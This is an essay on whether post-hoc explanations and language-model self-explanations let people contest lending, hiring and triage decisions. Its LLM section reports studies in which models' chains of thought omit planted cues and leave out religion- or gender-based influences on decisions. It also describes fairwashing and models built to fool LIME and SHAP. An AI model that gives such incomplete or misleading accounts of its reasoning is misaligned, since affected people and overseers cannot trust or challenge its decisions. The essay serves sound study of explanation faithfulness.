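A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose a model uses only income, and it gives Leo a score of 40 and the reference group an average of 60. The shares must add up to −20, so income gets −20. One such model would raise Leo's score if he earned another £1,000, and another would lower it because of a fault in how it treats incomes just above his. Both models produce the same explanation, because the share depends on the reference group, most of whom have incomes far from Leo's. Leo wants to know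 how the model treats incomes close to his.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They imagine a user who must decide from the attribution alone which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case. Sensitivity is the probability that the user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that the user rules it out when the model does not. In the worst case over all the models that the user considers possible,

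$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The theorem applies only to types of model, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough to behave one way near Leo and another way further away. It does not apply to linear models, for which the usual reading of an attribution is correct.

A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

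A Shapley value of zero is just as easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. This does not follow, because the model could still respond to that rule.

They recommend running the model again instead. To find out whether the output responds to one feature, a user can try random nearby values of it. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n tries detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with probability

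$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a probability of about 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows very fast with the number of features. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability of over 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. A bank could do that overnight, but an applicant can't do it without access to the model.

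### What the recipient must already know

Günther and colleagues put a more general question: does an explanation tell its recipient anything about the model that the decision did not? Suppose Leo knows his score and knows that the lender uses a decision tree. Many possible trees would give him that score. Once he has the explanation, he can discard every tree that would have produced a different one. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if discarding those trees narrows down what the model might predict for other people. In symbols,

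$$\Pr_{S}\left(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\right)>0$$

Here S is a random sample of other people. The set F_predict contains every model consistent with Leo's score, and F_explain contains those also consistent with his explanation. The notation |_S means that only the predictions for the people in S count. The formula means that, for at least some samples, the models in F_explain allow fewer patterns of predictions than those in F_predict.

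If the lender's tree can be as deep as it likes, a SHAP explanation fails this test. A deep tree can isolate each person in the sample in a tiny region of its own, give them any prediction, and still produce the shares that Leo received. He can therefore discard trees without learning anything about how the model treats those people. The proofs for the other methods use the same trick of altering the model in places too small for the sample to notice. What restores information depends on the method:

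| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | the slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
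| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the score cannot change quickly and the recipient also learns the score of the changed case |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | it is informative for all the kinds of model above |

The nearest counterfactual does well because it describes the model's decisions across a whole region. If the closest approved case differs from Leo's by £3,000 of debt, the model refuses everyone whose case is closer to his than that. An anchor without exceptions also covers a whole region. But in practice, counterfactual tools rarely guarantee finding the nearest case, and the Anchors software allows some exceptions.

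Collecting more explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation of a given type is uninformative, any finite number of them is uninformative too (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap). A campaign group that pooled a thousand refusal letters would have the same problem unless it also knew something about the model.

These results are less damning than they sound. In them, Leo can discard a model only if it is impossible, not if it is merely far-fetched, and a lender has little reason to build a model full of tiny exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to later work. But an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out some behaviour in even a tiny region, so it can meet that standard and still be useless to Leo. Lenders should therefore tell people how complicated their models are, so that people can draw firmer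 conclusions from an explanation. For example, a tree of depth six can give at most 64 different answers.

### Choosing a convenient reason

All this applies even when the lender is trying to help. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where it is not. A developer and a doctor improving a cancer-detection tool both want the most revealing explanation, but a bank dealing with an applicant who may sue it benefits from an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to challenge.

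Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let the bank influence the explanation without making a false statement: the method, the method's settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. They ran four methods on one person's case, using the same model and 12 features. The standard version of SHAP gave a large share of the weight to the first feature, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth.

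*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group, or if they had double the income. If both statements are true, the bank can give only the one about income.

Developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations hide how they make decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based their decisions purely on race or gender, but LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for them. They used data on defendants, neighbourhoods and loan applicants.

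A dishonest company could also leave its model alone and publish a misleading summary of it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) started with a model that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The share of men who got the favourable prediction was 13 percentage points higher than the share of women, and the researchers used this gap to measure unfairness. They then found a short list of rules that matched the model's output for 91 per cent of people but had a gap of only about 6 points. For every woman they studied who got the unfavourable prediction, they could also find a set of rules that gave the same result and treated men and women similar to her equally.

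*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later showed that such summaries can also fit people outside the original group. An auditor therefore cannot count on exposing a misleading summary by testing it on new cases.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and none involved a real company caught cheating. I worry less about elaborate deception than about the ordinary choice of method and reference group, which a lender has to make anyway and can defend as good practice.

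### Can outsiders audit the explanations?

An outside auditor could in principle check whether a company's explanations are honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg examined this idea in *Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard* (2024), and Günther and colleagues cite the paper for the conclusion that such auditing is hard. Their own theorem about multiple explanations also suggests this, because even many explanations need not determine what the model does in other cases.

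Access to the model makes it much easier for an auditor to detect bias. Aïvodji and colleagues ran an auditing program on both the biased income model and its fair-looking summary. Gender was the second most important feature in the model but the least important in the summary. An auditor who could run the model would have found the bias, while one who saw only the summary would have cleared the company.

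An auditor who can run the model hardly needs the explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an audit of explanations can at best check that they are consistent with the decisions, and that it usually makes more sense to test the decisions directly. To find out whether a bank discriminates by sex, an auditor can change the sex on a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. This test would miss discrimination through features that stand in for sex, but the bank could not hide the result by choosing a different explanation method.

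### Can anyone contest a decision with an approximate explanation?

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) concludes that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of supporting contestation. On this view, contesting a decision means examining the reasoning behind it and finding a specific point to dispute. LIME and SHAP generate explanations through a separate procedure with no formal relationship to that reasoning, so someone who disputes their output is disputing an approximation rather than the model.

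Leonelli argues this from earlier literature and does not test it. The proposed alternative is to have a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how facts affect one another's probabilities, do the reasoning while a language model handles the text. That would give people something definite to dispute. But Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has yet solved the problem of translating reliably between the two. (Explanations that language models write about their own decisions raise separate problems.)

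The criticism is fair when someone wants to dispute the model's logic. Leo cannot use a SHAP share to show that the model weighs debt too heavily, because the lender can reply that a different reference group gives a different share. But the criticism is too broad as a claim about all post-hoc explanations. Exact SHAP shares have a formal relationship to the model, since a fixed formula derives them from its outputs, but they don't measure what people usually want to know. A counterfactual, such as the claim that the model would approve Leo with £8,000 of debt, can be exactly true, and running the model once is enough to check it.

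Leonelli's definition also leaves out complaints about the facts. Aisha could show that her bank had the wrong debt-to-income ratio without understanding the model's reasoning. Even a rough explanation would help her if it named the ratio, but she could not tell beforehand whether the explanation had named the right feature.

Developers are in a much stronger position. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations have many uses when everyone wants the same thing, and Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations can still be useful rules of thumb for finding faults in code. When LIME suggested that the classifier of religious posts relied on the word "Posting", the classifier's developers could count how often the word appeared in the training data, delete it and run the classifier again, so a wrong suggestion would have wasted only an afternoon.

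This defence depends on developers checking. Some practitioners told Krishna and colleagues that they pick a favourite method, so they may not check. The defence also does not apply to the applicant, who usually gets one explanation, cannot run the model, and may have only one chance to appeal.

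## Can a language model explain its own decision?

LIME, SHAP and the other methods described so far explain a model from outside. But people can ask a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to explain its own decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes this as a common way to supervise models that screen job applications or grade written work.

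A language model can give its reasons in a chain of thought, which it writes before it answers, or in a self-explanation, which it writes afterwards. Both are in ordinary English, so an applicant can read them far more easily than a list of SHAP shares. But the model produces them as it produces any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites the argument that a model has no access to information about how it reached its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. A chain of thought is somewhat more likely to be faithful because the model uses that text when it writes the answer, but the answer can still depend on parts of the input that the text never mentions.

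*A Removal Based Approach* distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence it. An applicant given an incomplete explanation may never learn what to dispute.

Lenders can also have another model make the decision and use a language model only to write the letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes proposals to have a language model turn SHAP results into prose, and warns that a fluent but ungrounded reason can be more persuasive than the correct one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that when language models were not given the credit model's ranking of features, the rankings they produced generally matched it poorly.

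### Adding a cue to the question

Researchers usually look for omissions by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. For each question and model, the procedure was:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B.
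3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue's influence.

The models switched in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the cue in about 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. It was also higher for cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79 per cent) than for cues presented as the model's own earlier answer (36 per cent).

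These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young got the main figures by having another language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, gave 83 per cent overall. For the professor cue, the first procedure gave 54 per cent and the second gave 97 per cent, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of a professor.

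People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers meant for users. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A refusal letter would normally contain only the final answer.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, with cues about the user's opinions. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the user's emails or notes reveal their politics. The researchers checked whether the model's answer followed those politics and whether its reasoning recorded a decision to do so. They calculated the rate of unrecorded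 influence as

$$\mathrm{UAR}=\mathrm{CFR}\,(1-\mathrm{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 40 per cent of those record the decision, the unrecorded rate is 30 per cent of all answers.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a document fetched by a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material instead of reading a summary. These results matter for lending and hiring, where a model would find most of its information in attached files, although Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not decisions about people. Telling the models to attribute every piece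 of information to its source narrowed the gap between fetched documents and user messages in seven models and widened it in four.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As Young recounts, these changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Young got 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that models have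 become more honest.

Asking the model a follow-up question helps only partly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that 11 models almost never mentioned a hint unprompted but reported noticing it when asked directly. When the researchers required models to report hints, the models also reported hints that did not exist.

### Hiring, lending and triage

Exam questions with planted hints are very different from loan applications. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a closer example, in which GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never gender.

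*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions. Its software proposes attributes that might affect the decision, writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and compares the decisions. It reports an attribute if the effect is statistically significant and the model cites the attribute in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changes. The study covered seven models making hiring, lending and university admissions decisions.

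Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its chains of thought, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

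An applicant who received that rejection could check the ratio, find it correct and give up. Someone has to run the same application with the religion changed to discover the effect of religion. Even the average effect would not show whether religion changed this applicant's decision, because a 3.7-point difference leaves most decisions unchanged.

The other unmentioned effects were similarly small. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some of the edits may have changed more than the intended attribute, and that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily unfair. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

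A model can also leave out how it weighs one kind of mistake against another. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied emergency triage, where a model decides whether to send a patient to hospital. Suppose a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless visit. If p is the probability of an emergency, sending the patient is the better choice when

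$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}$$

The threshold is about 17 per cent when r = 5 and 50 per cent when r = 1. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of an emergency should therefore go to hospital if r = 5 but not if r = 1.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability and the decision separately, then worked out which value of r best fitted the decisions. The implied values varied widely between models and could change when the same model spent longer reasoning. The researchers also examined published results for ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48 per cent of clear emergencies. When they told its reported underlying model that missed emergencies were five or ten times as bad as needless visits, it caught roughly 50 per cent more of them. Unstated priorities did not explain the whole shortfall, and the researchers did not examine the models' stated reasons. But an explanation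 could list a patient's symptoms accurately and still omit the priority that led the model to advise staying at home.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

Another test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. They asked each model to change a case so that it would give the opposite answer, then gave it the changed case in a new conversation. Each task used only two to four features, so the researchers could also run every combination of feature values and find the smallest change that reversed the answer.

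When the models could suggest any change, it almost always worked but was usually far bigger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest possible house in 46 per cent of cases. That is like telling Leo that he would have got his loan if he were a millionaire. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the share of suggestions that worked on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent, so an applicant who followed such advice could still be refused. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working change only 15 per cent of the time.

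Training can improve these predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers gave two misleadingly named variables neutral names, it did so in one of 30. They then used many such results to train models to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. The models predicted much better after training, even on prompts from a new source. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

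A lender does not need such predictions because it can run the model on the changed case. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of anyone with access to the model. The lender should run this test before putting any claim of the form "we would have approved you if" in a letter.

### Can incomplete reasoning still expose errors?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that stated reasoning can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. The loan experiment supports this. Plausible reasoning about debt did not reveal the effect of religion, and the researchers found that effect without relying on it, by comparing decisions.

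*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the added-cue test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out most of a large model's calculation. Many chains of thought that failed the cue test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half for some models.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their 7,000 pairs of cases came mostly from real data on matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted each decision with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement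 that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Acc is the proportion of correct predictions. If observers get 80 per cent right without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the score is 5/20, or 25 per cent. The measured scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some self-knowledge.

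However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and kill the men, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that driving straight would kill the women, it swerved into the men.

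I think the reply succeeds for developers and auditors, who can test whatever an explanation suggests, as they can with LIME. A chain of thought that mentions an applicant's religion is worth investigating even if other chains leave it out. For an individual applicant, Barez and colleagues' warning matters more, because religion may have affected the decision even if the letter doesn't mention it.

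### A refusal letter

An applicant can still use a stated reason to expose a factual error, as Aisha could with her debt-to-income ratio. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on small loans, and the model rejects Maya's application. The reason given in her letter is that she missed three credit-card payments in the past year. Her statements show that she paid on time every month, and the lender discovers that it mixed up her file with another customer's.

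Maya has proved the stated reason false, but not that it caused the refusal. The model may have refused her because her application was chatty. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without citing the tone. Suppose the lender corrects Maya's file and runs the model again, and it refuses her again, citing low savings. That reason matches her records, so she has nothing to correct. Her bank statements can't show whether her writing style affected the decision. The lender could test that by running her application many times in her own words and many times in formal English, with the same facts, and comparing the approval rates.

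An explanation can leave out something the applicant needs to know, even when the rules are written down and the reason it gives did apply. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain decisions that came from fixed rules, including American rules on public housing, food aid and student aid. One family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone ruled them out of public housing. Gemma-4-12B's explanation included only the assets. If the family reduced their assets and reapplied, the housing agency would refuse them again because of the home.

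When a refusal had several grounds, 37 per cent of the explanations that fully stated at least one true ground still left out something the person would have to change. The five most advanced models did much better, citing enough in 92 to 99 per cent of these refusals. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models. Arunkumar recommends generating these explanations from the rules. Maya's lender cannot do that, because its language model does not decide by written rules.

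## If an explanation is true, does it show that the decision was wrong?

Even a faithful and complete explanation may not show whether the decision was right, because it describes only how the model reached its answer. To judge that the answer is wrong, someone has to compare that description with something outside the model, and most people use common sense.

### When an explanation looks absurd

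In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) discuss a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict how badly pneumonia patients would fare. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that this is suspect, and the doctors could also work out the cause. People with asthma monitor their breathing, so they came to hospital earlier, and staff considered them high-risk and treated them faster. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of it would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

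Selbst and Barocas's next example, a model that links survival to skin cancer, is harder to interpret. Nobody has a ready explanation for a link between skin cancer and pneumonia, but that doesn't prove the link is a fluke. They also mention a real finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. An executive at the company suggested that such people are informed consumers, which may be true, but people can invent such a story for almost anything. In another well-known case, LIME revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had the snow, and realised the story would have sounded just as convincing the other way round.

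Common sense therefore catches obvious mistakes but is little help with strange cases. Those cases matter because people use machine learning largely to find patterns that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas would rather judge a model by how its developers built it and why they made their choices.

### Four levels of error

Suppose the applicant's common sense is right and the explanation really does conflict with it. Freiesleben and colleagues worked out what the applicant could then prove. They distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest:

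| Level | What is wrong | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the applicant would go on to do | a(r) ≠ y |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the applicant's true features justify | a(r) ≠ d(x) |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some nearby case wrongly | a(z) ≠ d(z) for some z near r |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some nearby case | m(z) ≠ p(z) for some z near r |

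Here x stands for the applicant's true features and r for the features on file. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The true probability that someone with features x repays is p(x), and the model's estimate of it is m(x). The correct decision d(x) is to approve the applicant if p(x) is above a threshold τ, while the lender's actual decision a(r) is to approve if m(r) is above τ. "Near" means within some chosen distance ε.

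Only the first two levels concern the decision about the individual applicant, and a decision can be wrong on one level but right on the other. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant whose finances all point to default, but who will win the lottery and repay. Refusing this person is normatively wrong because they would repay, but epistemically right given their finances. Since nobody can observe repayment before the lender decides, applicants will usually have to contest the decision on the second level.

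The bottom level is very easy to reach, because almost every model's estimates are slightly off for somebody. A lender could therefore admit this without conceding anything significant.

### Three conflicts with common sense

Freiesleben and colleagues pair each of three everyday rules with a common type of explanation that can conflict with it.

Under the continuity rule, people with almost the same features should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can show that a model breaks this rule. In a German credit dataset, a decision tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved them if they had asked for 1,382. If the rule applies here, one of those decisions must be wrong. The explanation does not show which, so the lender could restore consistency by refusing both.

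The monotonicity rule is that a change in one feature should always push the estimate in the same direction. Asking for a bigger loan, for example, should never help. For the same applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, which suggests that it did help. If the model were accurate near this applicant, its estimates would never rise with the amount, and LIME's rising line would fit them badly. The model must therefore be inaccurate somewhere nearby if the line fits well enough that

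$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(z)-m(z))^2\bigr]<\operatorname{Var}(w_k z_k)$$

The left side is the average squared gap between LIME's formula g and the model's estimate m over the altered copies z. On the right, w_k is the weight LIME gives feature k, and z_k is that feature's value in each copy. Var, the variance, measures how much their product varies between copies. The proof also requires LIME to vary the features independently.

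The last rule concerns sufficient reasons, such as the belief that anyone with certain savings should get a long loan. Anchors can show that the model treats other conditions as sufficient for a refusal. In the German data, one anchor covered 83 applicants, all of whom the tree refused. Ten of them also met the conditions of a rule that Freiesleben and colleagues had chosen as a sufficient reason to approve. If that rule is correct, the tree refused those ten wrongly. More generally, if an anchor has a precision of 1 − δ and more than a share δ of the nearby cases meet both sets of conditions, at least one nearby decision must be wrong.

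So a conflict over continuity or sufficient reasons reaches the third level, while a conflict over monotonicity reaches only the fourth. One of their counterexamples, slightly altered, shows why the applicant's own refusal can stand. Suppose the model uses a single feature, from 0 to 1, that equals the true probability of repayment, and the lender's threshold is 0.5. The model is faulty and doubles the true probability for everyone below 0.5.

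| | The applicant | The counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant can truthfully complain that the model treats two nearly identical people differently. But the mistake was approving the other person, and correcting it would not help the applicant.

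Above 0.5, the same model's estimates fall as the feature rises. For someone at 0.6, LIME would accurately show this slope, although the slope itself is in the wrong direction. Yet the model approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, and they all deserve approval. The LIME result is the weakest of the three because the estimates are wrong here even though no nearby decision is.

These conflicts are still useful to developers. The tree that favoured larger loans was right about 68 per cent of test applicants. Approving everybody would have worked slightly better, because 70 per cent of applicants in the dataset were good risks.

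### How much depends on the assumptions

The three results depend on the everyday rule being correct, and often it isn't. A lender may approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes may go with unstable self-employment, so a higher income can sometimes justify a lower estimate. In such cases, a conflict with the rule doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

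The result on sufficient reasons also needs a qualification. If a correct rule entitles everyone who has repaid three loans to a fourth, and the applicant has repaid three, the refusal is wrong. The person in Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample does not meet the rule's conditions, so this does not apply to them. But an applicant who does meet the conditions does not need an anchor, because the rule and the repayment history already prove that the refusal was wrong.

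Extra evidence can also strengthen a conflict over continuity. If an auditor could show that the lender was right to approve the near-identical applicant, the continuity rule would imply that it was wrong to refuse this one. Applicants rarely have that evidence, but Huang and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review, so they could accept the conflict without it. A lender whose model rewards people for borrowing more should find out why, even if the refusal turns out to be right.

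Freiesleben and colleagues' most consequential choice is to judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. They reason that most disputes never reach a court, and that a lender will find it hard to dismiss proof that it has broken its own rules. The drawback is that this approach can't be used to criticize the rules themselves. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses forecasts of default to find people in neglected communities who will accept an interest rate higher than their risk warrants. Every decision could be correct by that lender's standards. Explaining the model would not expose the practice, which anyone can condemn without looking at the model.

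Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that an "epistemically correct" decision can still reflect past discrimination in the data, but they leave such objections to research on fairness. They also assume that a lender and a creditworthy applicant both want the loan to go ahead, though they accept that many real disputes are more hostile.

### A true explanation of a wrong refusal

Their proof that a wrong decision implies an error somewhere nearby also requires the features on file to be correct. Leo's loan is an example of what happens when they are incorrect.

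Suppose £12,000 of the £20,000 debt in Leo's file is a car loan he has already repaid, so he owes only £8,000. The lender's model gives someone with his income and £8,000 of debt a score of 60, which is above the pass mark of 55, so the lender should have approved him.

The letter gives debt as the main reason for the refusal. That explanation is faithful, because SHAP attributes 15 of the 20 points between Leo and Ruth to debt. It is also sensible, since people who owe more are riskier borrowers. The model may be accurate for every case near the one on file, in which case there is no conflict with common sense to find, and no error even at the lowest of the four levels. The refusal is still wrong at the second level, because the file that the model assessed correctly does not describe the real applicant.

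Leo might read the word "debt" and accept it, because he does owe money. If the lender had compared him with Omar instead, Leo would have checked his own income and found nothing wrong. A counterfactual with figures would be more useful. If the lender wrote that it would have approved him with debts of £8,000, Leo would notice that he owes exactly that. But this would help only because he could then work out that the lender has a different figure on file. To find the mistake itself, he needs to see the lender's list of his debts, which still includes the car loan. Selbst and Barocas make a related point about Wachter and colleagues, whose one example of using a counterfactual to contest a decision involves inaccurate or missing data, not a bad inference.

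Once Leo proves that he repaid the loan, the lender must either approve him or stop trusting its model, because the model approves him when given the correct figures. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues count an incorrect record among the few kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

### Which faults would a counterfactual reveal?

Huang and Grote list ways a decision can be faulty and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal each one.

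Counterfactual explanations are most useful for showing discrimination. A counterfactual showing that Kenji would have got the job if he were white may be enough on its own for a complaint. Discrimination is a fault in how the model decides, so a true description of the model can reveal it. Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because they look for prediction errors, which depend on facts about the world that the model does not contain.

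Many discrimination cases need further evidence, though. Kyle Behm's personality test kept him out of one job after another, and the relevant counterfactual was that a better score would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his score but did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same condition and the same counterfactual might have had none.

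There may also be too many counterfactuals to check. A hiring model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. If there are n suspect features, each with one alternative value, a full check takes 2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

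The next kind of fault is relying on a pattern that holds for most people but not for the person the decision is about. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the model would have rated his risk lower if he were not vegan. That is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a shortage of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply to him.

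The counterfactual gives Yaojun something specific to dispute, if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are connected. But even if he shows that the model's reason is wrong, its prediction of his risk may still be right, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

Counterfactuals are least efficient at finding mistakes in the data or in a calculation, such as Aisha's wrong debt-to-income ratio. These mistakes occur more or less at random, so the bank cannot design its explanations to reveal them. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual is rarely enough. They propose letting people put several questions of their own to the model, with a caseworker's help.

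### Are human reasons any better?

Human officials also explain their decisions afterwards, and their explanations may be no more faithful than a machine's. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons later. A loan officer who warms to a well-dressed applicant may sincerely believe that they approved the loan because of the applicant's steady job. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, therefore suspect that machines are held to a higher standard than people.

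Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they think the kind of explanation people give for everyday human actions should satisfy it. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, it is enough to know that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Nobody asks for a description of what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". They think such a rule could block the most accurate systems in law, medicine and finance, where human decision-makers cannot meet that standard either.

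Karlan and Kugelberg also think there is no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal a wrong decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right to an explanation. Leo's case supports their view, because a copy of his file would have helped him more than any explanation, but Kenji's case weakens it, because he could read every line of his file without learning that his race had counted against him.

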